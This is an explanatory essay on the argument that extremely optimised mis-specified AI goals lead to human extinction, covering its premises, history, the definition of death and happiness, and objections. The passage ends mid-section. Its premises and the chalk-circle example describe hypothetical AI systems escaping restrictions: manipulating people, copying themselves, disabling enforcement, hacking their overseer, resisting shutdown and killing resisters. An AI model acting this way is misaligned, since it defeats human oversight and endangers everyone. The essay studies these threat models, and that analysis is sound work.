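# The argument that imperfectly specified goals, optimised to the extreme, would end in human extinction

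## The argument and the terms it uses

Extinction-level Goodhart's law is the hypothesis that humanity would go extinct if a powerful enough system pursued virtually any goal to the extreme. The name extends Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that measures stop working once people aim at them. The hypothesis comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where the worry is that a system's makers will give it a slightly wrong goal.

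Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, stated the hypothesis in this form and set out an argument for it in four premises. They remain agnostic about whether it is true. They wanted to work out what a mathematical model must contain to test such an argument. They offer the argument as representative of what earlier writers had said, and don't claim that it is original or the best of its kind. It does seem representative. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for example, lays out a similar case, in which useful goals that are not "extinction-level bad" appear hard to find, partly because most goals create incentives to control everything.

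The argument is about accidents in which makers who mean no harm build an AI that acts in the world in pursuit of goals other than the ones they intended. It does not cover people using AI as a weapon, or a society slowly losing control of its own institutions. Kovarik and colleagues also assume that the system can optimise without limit, and leave open whether anyone could build such a system.

### Goals, proxies and optimisation

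A goal specification defines what a system should pursue. It may be a formula written by a programmer, a pattern learned from examples, or an instruction in ordinary English. It must rank the system's options from better to worse, but the ranking need not depend only on results. Kovarik and colleagues allow goals based on duties, provided that the goal still singles out some actions as best.

True utility is a function that ranks every possible state of the world by what humans value. Nobody has written this function down, so designers use a proxy, a simpler or learned goal that usually rises and falls with true utility. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. A goal is mis-specified if it ranks some outcomes differently from true utility, as nearly every proxy does.

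Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from this wording. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam marks, its teachers will start teaching to the exam, and the marks will become a poorer proxy for what the pupils know. Charles Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was about statistical regularities, which he expected to collapse once somebody used them for control.

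*Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional case, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks the option with the highest proxy score is partly selecting for noise. A careful statistician can correct for much of that. The extremal case is worse, because the search for a high score leads into unfamiliar conditions where the proxy and the goal no longer move together, often with little warning. The argument for extinction relies mostly on the extremal case because it concerns extreme optimisation.

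Optimisation power measures how strongly a process concentrates outcomes on those that rank highest by its goal. Someone who picks the best of three flats exerts a little, and someone who picks the best of all the flats in the country exerts more. Extreme optimisation is the limit, where the process reaches the best attainable outcome by its own goal. In an announcement of the paper *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik admits to not yet knowing how to formalise extreme optimisation.

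The last two terms, final goal and instrumental goal, come from philosophy. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, as most people pursue money. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses about how these goals relate to intelligence. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. The four-premise argument needs something like the first thesis because a sufficiently intelligent system would correct its own faulty goal if intelligence brought good goals with it. It also needs something like the second, because a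 faulty goal might be harmless if different final goals did not lead to similar instrumental ones.

### The four premises

Kovarik and colleagues attach a reason to each premise. In plain words:

1. Attempts to specify human values completely will be imperfect, whether people spell the values out or point to them indirectly. The concepts that matter to people, such as happiness, humans and being alive, rest on abstractions and assumptions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics, which makes them hard to capture formally.
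2. A mis-specified goal, with nothing else to constrain it, creates instrumental incentives to disrupt the environment. A system can modify almost anything around it, or take it apart for resources.
3. Disruption of this sort, taken to the extreme, would kill everyone, directly or indirectly. Humans depend on their bodies and surroundings to live. They would also object to a good deal of disruption that they could survive, and this gives the system a reason to get rid of them first.
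4. Restrictions on what the system may do will, by default, fail if the system is powerful enough. The real world offers ample ways around them.

Kovarik and colleagues name four ways a system can get around a restriction. It can act through others, by giving a person detailed instructions or by nudging governments, organisations and markets. It can build tools, successors or copies of itself that the restriction does not cover. It can hack or dismantle the mechanism that enforces the restriction, since that mechanism is also part of the world. Or it can do something nobody foresaw, because people do not know all of physics or everything that follows from the laws they do know.

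In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the argument has the form

A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4).

A critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of its first three premises. To refute the fourth, a critic has to rule out all four escape routes, and Kovarik and colleagues allow that there may be others. The argument needs both the premise about values and the premise about restrictions, because people could prevent the harm either by giving the system exactly the right goal or by limiting what it can do in pursuit of a wrong one.

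### A system that maximises smiles

Suppose a company trains a powerful AI to maximise the number of smiling humans. People tend to smile when they are content, so the goal is a decent proxy for contentment. A system with modest abilities could only raise the count in ordinary ways, by telling jokes or helping people with their problems.

Whatever test the system uses to identify smiling humans will fit the smiles that exist today, but it may also accept things that nobody has made yet. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that it accepts microscopic pictures of smiling humans. Real people would then be a very inefficient use of matter. If each picture weighed a microgram, the matter in one 70-kilogram adult, who can supply only one smile, would make seventy billion pictures. The system would meet its goal far better by filling the solar system with these pictures.

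Tiny pictures are harmless in themselves, but making them takes material and energy, and the best way to get enough of both might be to dismantle large parts of the Earth. Kovarik and colleagues make the same point about wireheading, a failure that looks even more harmless, in which a system hacks itself and sets its own reward to the maximum. Such a system could still do better by making sure that it survives for a very long time, or by running many copies of itself at high speed, and both would take resources.

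Humans need the Earth that the system is taking apart, so they would die as a by-product. They might die sooner if they tried to stop the system, as people who do not want a solar system full of pictures would, because killing them may be the way to end the resistance that takes the fewest resources. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than keeping one in jail. The system could do this without disliking anybody. For it to prefer an option that spared people but used more resources, its designers would have had to instil a fair part of human values in it already, which the first premise makes doubtful.

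Kovarik and colleagues use another example for the case where the designers anticipated some of this and confined the system. A robot that is useful for answering hard questions is ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could offer a human the rule of the Earth in exchange for following its instructions, upload its code to a nearby computer over WiFi, rub out the chalk, or damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the line. It might also discover an input that "hacks" its human overseer into lifting the order. A chalk line is far cruder than a serious safety measure, so the ease of crossing it is no evidence that a serious one would fail. Kovarik and colleagues use all these cases to illustrate what the premises mean and take no view on how likely any of them is.

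### Where the argument came from

The oldest version is the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and had his wish granted literally. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the theme to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which recalled tales of magic that grants exactly what is asked and gave some modern counterparts. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than can be sold. A machine that learns strategy from war games with badly chosen rules may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener thought much of the danger came from speed. If people cannot step in before a machine has finished, he argued, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

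Stephen Omohundro added the part of the argument about resources. In a 2008 talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argued that unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources.

The smiley-face example comes from a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2001 Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and take human happiness as their innate value. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any living person and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also accused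 Yudkowsky of confusing a general framework, reinforcement learning, with one particular algorithm. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the examples a machine learns from cannot determine how it will classify things unlike any of them. Yudkowsky also argued that even a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile could wire a real face into a permanent grin and start making copies. This second reply is the stronger one, because it holds even if the machine recognises smiles as well as Hibbard claimed.

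Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named this kind of failure perverse instantiation. As Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises it, the AI does what people ask, but what they ask turns out to be easiest to satisfy in unforeseen and destructive ways. In the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the general point in almost mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. For example, a delivery system that minimises journey time, with no term for pedestrian safety, will give up any amount of safety to save a second. The qualifier "often" matters because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes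 variance minimisation* points out, the remark is not obviously true when the objective asks only for ordinary, plausible values of the k variables. The system may then have no need to push the others to extremes.

People still make the argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that is instructed to maximise human happiness and manipulates the biology behind happiness signals. It also describes a slower variant, in which small differences between the intended goal and the actual one cause damage over decades. A newer objection, in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, is that the most advanced systems are now language models, which learn from human text and behave in a much more human way than Russell, Yudkowsky or Bostrom had anticipated.

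### How much optimisation, and for which goals

Kovarik and colleagues call their hypothesis the weak version of the law. It is weak because it concerns only the limit, where optimisation has no ceiling, and predicts nothing about how far optimisation will in fact go. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" for something else, the case in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal but does no harm.)

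One can make "pursued to the extreme" more exact by looking only at how a goal ranks outcomes. A goal favours extinction in the limit if, above some point in its ranking, everybody is dead in every outcome. This could be true of the smile-maximiser's goal even though many outcomes with living people score well. A solar system packed with pictures, except for one garden where ten billion humans live happily, would get an enormous score, but filling the garden with pictures too would score higher.

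A stronger claim sounds nearly the same. Write G for a goal and O for an amount of optimisation power. The two claims are then:

- Weak version (∀G ∃O): for virtually every goal G there is some power O at which pursuing G leads to extinction.
- Uniform version (∃O ∀G): there is some power O beyond which pursuing virtually any goal G leads to extinction.

The two versions differ only in the order of "every" and "some". The difference shows up in an endless series of goals, each closer to human values than the one before, where the first becomes lethal at one unit of power, the second at two, and the hundredth at a hundred. Every goal in the series has a dangerous level, so the weak version holds. The uniform version fails because no single level is dangerous for all of them. In that case, people who improve a goal can safely use a more powerful system. If the uniform version holds, then past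 a certain level of power hardly any improvement short of perfection will help.

If the list of goals is finite, the gap can be closed in theory. The largest of the goals' danger levels is dangerous for all of them, provided extra power never makes a lethal goal safe again. But that level could be absurdly high, and the builders of a particular system want to know the smallest amount of power that is dangerous for the goal they have.

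A quantitative version of the law would relate the goal, how strongly it is optimised and the quality of the result. For a single goal, it would have to locate at least three thresholds: where further optimisation starts to make things worse, where the result becomes worse than if nobody had optimised at all, and where everyone dies. If the thresholds lie far apart, people would see the damage early and could stop, fix the goal and carry on, but if they lie close together, the first warning may come too late to use.

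"Virtually any" has to allow for at least two exceptions. A system whose goal is to shut down at once, or which ranks every course of action equally, has no use for more power and threatens nobody. A complete and correct specification of human values would presumably be safe as well. These exceptions are uncomfortable because the first kind of goal is useless and the second, by the first premise, is out of reach. It is unclear how much else the phrase exempts, since Kovarik and colleagues deliberately leave the definition loose.

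In this argument, "extinction" means that literally everyone dies. One commenter on Kovarik's announcement found this definition odd, because whether everyone dies could depend on such remote questions as whether aliens would pay an AI for emulated human minds. The commenter suggested using a better than even chance that the AI kills more than a billion people instead. Kovarik replied that this alternative would also include disasters after which humans still control their future.

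A sceptic about AI risk can accept the weak version without contradiction. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that accompanies the paper of the same name, states the law informally as "if you optimise an imperfectly aligned goal sufficiently hard, you die", and notes that one may agree and still expect "sufficiently hard" to be unreachable in practice. A sceptic may also think that people will build systems whose goals do not call for unlimited optimisation, or that they will keep correcting the goals as problems appear. Such a sceptic can grant all four premises about the limit and dispute only how close any real machine will come to it.

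## Why "happiness" and "being alive" resist full definition

The first premise depends on how hard it is to tie words such as "happiness" and "being alive" to a physical description of the world. People seldom notice the difficulty because they learn and use these words in ordinary cases. A powerful system could arrange matter in ways nobody has seen, and its goal would still have to rank the results. Kovarik and colleagues therefore dismiss as uninformative any mathematical model in which the system picks between actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the labels assume this difficulty has already been solved. They add that people may not even know the right language yet for describing how the world fundamentally works.

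The premise also covers indirect attempts to specify values, such as telling a system to work out what people want from what they do.

### When is a person dead?

*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) traces how mechanical ventilators made "being alive" harder to define in the middle of the twentieth century, though it still looks like an easier concept than "happiness". For most of history the heart, lungs and brain failed at nearly the same time, so it hardly mattered which of them a definition mentioned. Ventilators could keep blood and oxygen moving through a body whose brain had permanently stopped. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. Its main reasons were practical ones, the burden on families and the cost to hospitals. The change also helped transplant surgeons, who could remove organs while blood was still flowing through them.

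Doctors and philosophers then argued about how much of the brain has to fail. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought permanent loss of consciousness was enough, so a patient who still breathed unaided could be dead. Paul Byrne, a neonatologist, thought the whole brain had to be physically destroyed, because a function that has stopped may start again. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most American states adopted from the early 1980s, set a standard between these two. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. The drafters left open how the two tests relate because they wanted a text that every state could accept. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number".

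Cases that fit the wording badly have since accumulated. Under the American Academy of Neurology's 2023 guideline, doctors may declare brain death even if parts of the brain still regulate hormones. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) points out that this conflicts with a law requiring the loss of all brain functions. In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, the neurologist Ariane Lewis notes that no country makes doctors test for hormones, and she wants the law to follow medical practice.

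The word "irreversible" has caused as much difficulty, because better resuscitation keeps making more losses of function reversible. The guideline replaced it with "permanent", which means that the function has gone and doctors will not try to restore it. Two patients could then be in the same physical state and only one would be dead, because doctors intend to revive the other. Even a perfect physical description of a body would not show whether the body met such a definition.

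NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) describes a hard case for the circulatory definition of death. Doctors declare a donor dead for lack of circulation and, minutes later, attach a pump that restores blood flow to the organs. Surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood from the brain. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that the organs come "from people who are no longer dead". In November 2026 the American transplant network approved its first national policy on the technique, to take effect on 6 December. The policy requires surgeons to cut holes in the clamped vessels as a second safeguard, but it does not settle whether the donors are dead.

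The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set out to revise the act in 2020. One proposal would have replaced the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma and the permanent loss of unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center objected in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that a person in a coma is alive. The commission paused the work in 2023 for lack of consensus, and its *Drafting Committees* page still lists it as "not currently active". In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed about forty experts from 18 countries. The experts agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, but they did not agree on a worldwide definition or on most of the practical details. Bernat, who made his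 own proposal in 1982, was a co-author.

The dispute over what counts as being alive is partly about religion and how to treat grieving families, so a complete theory of physics would not end it. But a designer who wants to write "alive" into a goal still has to take a side. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have worked on the wording for more than fifty years without finding a definition that covers every case.

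### Frozen and simulated people

If a system has the goal of keeping as many people alive as possible, somebody has to tell it whether a frozen person counts as alive. A few companies store bodies in liquid nitrogen in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Surgeons do something milder in certain operations on the aorta. They cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the heart, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for about half an hour. If being alive meant currently having a working heart or brain, those patients would count as dead during the operation and alive again afterwards.

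The definition therefore needs a word like "irreversible", but whether a loss is irreversible depends on what someone can reverse. A system with far better medical skills than ours could truthfully count nearly every well-preserved body as alive. Its safest plan might then be to freeze the whole population to prevent accidents. If the definition uses "permanent" instead, whether someone counts as alive depends on what the system plans to do. It could freeze everyone and still count them as alive, provided it firmly intended to thaw them at some very distant date.

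A simulated person raises the opposite problem. A computer might run a copy of someone's brain so detailed that the copy talks, remembers and complains as the original did. The copy has no heart or brain stem, so the act's tests cannot be applied to it. If the goal counts simulations as people, the system might replace everybody with simulations, which need far less room and food. But if simulations are conscious and the goal leaves them out, it gives the system no reason to protect them. Philosophers have not settled whether such a copy would be conscious, so designers have no agreed answer to rely on.

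### What a maximiser of happiness would make

People disagree about what happiness is even before anyone tries to define it in physical terms. Some philosophers say it is pleasure, a balance of good feelings over bad ones. Others say it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which surveys measure by asking people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. Objective-list theories, which are strictly about well-being rather than happiness, hold that things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person even when they bring no pleasure.

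A system that maximised pleasure would look for whatever physical process met its definition of pleasure, then produce as much of it as possible from each kilogram of matter. It might begin by stimulating the brains of existing people, but brain tissue that only felt pleasure would be more efficient because it would need no limbs, memories or friends.

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that pleasure is not all that people want, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they chose, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought that people have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and the machine supplies only the feeling of it. Felipe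 De Brigard tested this intuition in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to say whether they would want to leave. In some versions of the story, about half chose to stay. People's reluctance to plug in may therefore come partly from attachment to the life they already have. This weakens Nozick's argument, but it does not make happiness easier for a designer to specify, because a survey of what people want from happiness would give different answers depending on how the question was framed.

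A system that maximised life satisfaction, as measured by people's ratings of their own lives, could lower people's standards or alter the part of the brain that produces the rating. If the goal were the average rating, the system could get rid of everyone who gives a low one. If the goal were the total, it could fill the available space with simple minds that rate their lives 10 out of 10 and do nothing else.

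An objective list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, avoids the worst of these outcomes. It would not count someone in Nozick's tank as having written a novel, or a slab of contented brain tissue as having friends. But the list adds more concepts to define, and "friendship" is no easier to define in physical terms than "happiness". A system using such a list might make pairs of minds that do nothing but care about each other, or people who gain knowledge by memorising ever more digits of pi. The designer would also have to decide how much friendship is worth how much knowledge.

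A convinced hedonist could accept the brain tissue as an excellent outcome, so these cases do not refute any of the accounts as philosophy. They do show how much each account relies on common sense to fill its gaps. Even if all philosophers agreed on hedonism, the designer would still need a test for which arrangements of matter feel pleasure.

### Leaving out one part of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that near misses can turn out very badly because human value has many parts and losing a single one can ruin the whole. The essay's best example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition would find the best experience there is and replay it until the end of time, because any change would lower its score. Another mind has the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything outside it, so it enjoys the sense of making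 great discoveries without discovering anything. A third has everything except consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the splendid civilisation it builds.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states the thesis in general form: if we modify an accurate description of human values and optimise the world for the modified version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original description.

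Whether this is true depends heavily on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If overall value is their average, a world that scores 1 on nine parts and 0 on the tenth gets 0.9, which most people would gladly accept. If it is their product, the same world gets 0. Consciousness seems to work like a factor in a product, because without it the other goods benefit nobody, while a sense of humour seems more like a term in an average. Yudkowsky claimed only that there is more than one part whose omission alone would be fatal, and allowed that many other omissions would not be.

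Even if designers listed the few essential parts and checked that the goal contained them, they would have trouble knowing that the list was complete. Hardly anyone asked to list human values would think of boredom, for example. People get bored without being told to, so in ordinary life nobody needs to think of it.

The fragility thesis is also about the future losing its worth, which could happen without human extinction. For example, the people who relive one perfect afternoon for ever are still alive. If the thesis is true, a mis-specified goal is much more serious, but the argument still needs its second and third premises to conclude that humans would go extinct.

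### When the model of the world changes

Even a complete definition might not keep its meaning. A system's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if the system learns more and replaces that model, the new one may not contain those things. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an "ontology" is the set of things a model contains.

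Let S be the set of states in the old model, and let the goal be a function U that scores each of them. The new model has a different set of states, S′, and U scores none of them. The system needs a translation φ that maps each new state to an old one, so that it can score a new state s′ as U(φ(s′)). U does not determine which translation to use.

Brain death is an example. Suppose the old model has two states, *alive* and *dead*, with scores of 1 and 0. The new model records separately whether the heart beats and whether the brain works, which makes four states. Two are easy to translate, because a person with both is alive and a person with neither is dead. The old model has no counterpart for a beating heart with a dead brain, or for a working brain in a body whose heart has stopped. Each of these could be translated as alive or dead, so there are four possible translations. All four give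 the same result for every case that anyone met before ventilators, so no amount of evidence from that time would show which was right.

De Blanc suggested that, for models with finitely many states, the system should prefer the translation that makes its actions' effects in the two models as similar as possible. This is reasonable, but it matches things by how they behave, and things that behave alike may not matter equally. De Blanc offered it as a first approach rather than a full solution.

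People go through such changes too. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, says the drafters of the 1980 act relied on evidence that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that the body soon dies once the brain has. It adds that this proved wrong during the attempt to revise the act, when it became clear that biological life can go on for years after brain death. The definition therefore lost part of its scientific basis while its wording stayed the same.

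People keep most of their values when their understanding of the world changes. Parents who learn that children consist of atoms still love their children. So values can be translated well into a new understanding, at least in the cases people have met so far. But people do this using judgement that nobody has written down, and a designer who wanted to rely on that judgement would first have to build it into the machine.

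### Reading values off behaviour

Designers who don't define what people want cannot rely on a system to infer it from behaviour alone, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what a person wants and how badly the person plans.

Suppose a woman drives to work along the coast, which takes 40 minutes, although the motorway takes 25. Each of these explanations fits what she did:

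| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A sea view, more than she wants the extra 15 minutes | Without mistakes |
| To arrive early | Well, but she wrongly believes that the motorway is closed |
| To arrive early | Perversely, always choosing the option that serves her goal worst |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

Depending on the case, a system designed to help her might protect the view, tell her about the motorway, take the wheel, or leave her alone. Watching her for a year would rule out many particular explanations, such as the closed motorway, but a little algebra shows that the ambiguity would remain.

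Let R be what a person wants, p the way they plan and π everything they do. Planning turns wants into behaviour, so π = p(R), and an observer sees only π. A perverse planner p\* treats every goal as p would treat its opposite, so p\*(R) = p(−R) for any R. Therefore p\*(−R) = p(R) = π, which means that someone who wanted the exact opposite of R and planned perversely would behave in the same way for their whole life.

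Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that the simplest explanation is preferable, gives little reason to favour a sensible planner over a perverse one, because p\* needs just one extra instruction, to reverse the goal. A second empty explanation, that the woman is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she in fact does, is also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that explanations of this kind are close to the simplest possible. The true explanation has to separate her real wants from her mistakes, which takes more description, so a preference for simplicity may well count against it.

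Asking her does not escape the result, because her answer is also behaviour, and people lie or misjudge themselves. An assumption about how behaviour relates to wants would help, for example that people mostly mean what they say when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Humans make such assumptions about each other all the time and usually get by. The theorem is consistent with this, since it rules out a purely indirect specification, in which designers supply observations but no views of their own about what people are like. Any assumptions they do supply will need specifying and could be wrong.

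### Contracts, courts and unwritten terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a faulty goal to an incomplete contract, a similar problem that economists recognised long ago. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything, it costs too much to write down even what they can foresee, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them.

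One of their examples is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path. A human worker would walk round the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases, because the worker knows that the employer would be furious if it broke and that a court would treat avoiding it as an implied duty. The robot knocks the vase over because going round it would take longer.

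The comparison invites an objection to the first premise: people manage their affairs with incomplete contracts and vague laws, so complete definitions can hardly be necessary. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) describes how British courts decide disputes about brain death without any statute that defines death. The American act was never meant to be perfect, and Clinton judges that it worked for over thirty years. An organ-removal measure before the Kentucky General Assembly defines a "death declaration" as a physician's formal finding, so hospitals can apply its rules without first settling what death is.

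Vagueness can even be an advantage. A tax law that lists forbidden schemes encourages people to invent one that isn't listed. A law against arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid tax is much vaguer but harder to get round, because a judge can apply it to schemes the legislators never imagined.

The objection is a good one, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept most of it. They conclude that AI systems will need something like the human ability to infer unwritten terms from a community's norms. Designers could then leave "alive" undefined, provided the system used the word as a sensible judge would and cared about using it that way. Language models, which learn words from human text, may already be able to use the word as a sensible judge would.

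Courts also rely on conditions that an extreme optimiser would upset. Hard cases reach them slowly and one at a time. In 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker without his family's consent, and a court took until 1972 to find that he had already been dead. Courts fill gaps in the law inconsistently, too. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that courts in Virginia and Nevada let doctors test for brain death without the family's consent, while courts in Montana and Kansas required consent for part of the test. A society can tolerate such delays and inconsistencies when the cases are rare and the people involved broadly want the law to work. It would cope less well with a system that produced millions of new borderline cases, each chosen because the wording allowed it.

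### Exact, or good enough

There is strong evidence that nobody can define "happiness" or "being alive" exactly, since hardly any everyday concept has an exact definition. But people still use concepts like "chair" and "adult" without serious trouble. The argument for extinction therefore has to show that nobody can specify happiness or being alive well enough for systems that optimise without limit.

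Suppose we could measure the error e in a goal, and that a system with optimisation power O can safely pursue any goal whose error is below some tolerance t(O). The first premise, as Kovarik and colleagues word it, amounts to e > 0 for every goal that people can realistically specify. But the argument works only if e is greater than t(O) once O is large enough. The first condition guarantees the second only if the tolerance shrinks to zero as power grows. If the tolerance levels off above zero, an imperfect goal could be safe at any power, and careful work might produce one.

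A definition's accuracy on today's cases gives little idea of its accuracy on the cases an optimiser would create. Thumma and colleagues put brain death at less than half of one percent of all deaths in the United States, so a definition of "being alive" that got every such case wrong would still classify more than 99 percent of deaths correctly. But that figure reflects how people die now. A system told to keep people alive as cheaply as possible might find that brain-dead bodies on ventilators cost less than people who travel and have children, and brain death would then become common.

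Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between intention and goal is inevitable, and that training adds another, because a system that learns from limited data with limited computing power will not exactly satisfy even a perfect objective. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, nobody can tell a harmless one from one that leads to disaster under strong optimisation. This is a persuasive reason for caution, but it does not establish that the gaps are dangerous, because gaps that nobody can classify may still be harmless.

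An optimist could also argue that avoiding extinction requires much less than getting human values right. A goal could define happiness badly and still leave everyone alive, provided that it defined "alive" well enough and put keeping people alive above everything else. Designers could add that ventilated bodies do not count as alive, that freezing people is forbidden, and that a simulation of a person does not replace them. But each addition blocks an outcome that someone has thought of, and the system would keep searching for others. There is no proof that such a list would have to be endless, but nobody has written one that is known to be long enough.

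## Whether machines that learn human concepts remove the problem

Designers would not need to list forbidden outcomes if the machine had already learned what "happy" and "alive" mean and acted on those meanings. Language models seem to have learned them. If asked whether a person with a permanently wired grin is happy, a current model will answer no and explain why. It can do this without a definition of happiness in terms of atoms, just as people can.

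The most serious objection to the first premise is that nobody has to define a concept in terms of physics if a machine can learn it from the way people use the word, much as children do.

### Barnett's objection

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) put the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued for years that it is hard to make an AI do what people intend. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting machine throws her out of it. Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. But Barnett noted that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, generally does what its users mean and gives reasonable answers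 to ethical questions.

Barnett claimed more than that GPT-4 understands human values. A machine that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent, which would make its understanding useless to a designer, but GPT-4 answers when people ask. Barnett therefore expected that designers could soon describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it is good, and use the answers as a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more, and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that the hard thing is to get a system that won't "disassemble literally everyone", rather than one with exactly human values. On this view, the complexity of human values shows only that machines must learn them, because nobody can write them out in code.

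By 2026 people were making the case more strongly. They said that ten years earlier nobody could convey to a computer what they meant by "happiness", but now anyone can do it in English, both when training a model and when talking to one. If they are right, arguments about AI risk from before about 2022 rest on an assumption that no longer holds. They still did not call the problem solved, because users can trick models into dropping their values, and models sometimes drop them without being tricked.

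### A goal written in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, specifies conduct in this way. OpenAI rewrote it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A programmer in the 1990s could not have used such sentences to instruct a machine, but OpenAI relies on the model to know what "harm" and "foreseeable" mean.

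The Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Another new part covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

OpenAI deliberately leaves a good deal to the model's judgement. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Suppose a user wants help persuading a frail father to give up driving. The model has to weigh respect for the father's agency against care for him and for other people on the road. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers,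 and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the written part of the goal is clearest in easy cases, where a model least needs guidance.

The Spec avoids part of the first premise because it does not require models to pursue true utility. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. A model that did this would need a decent grasp of what the people it is dealing with are asking for and what they would object to, but not a ranking of every possible state of the world.

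But a text has no effect on a model's behaviour until somebody trains the model to act on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

### Knowing what people mean and being moved by it

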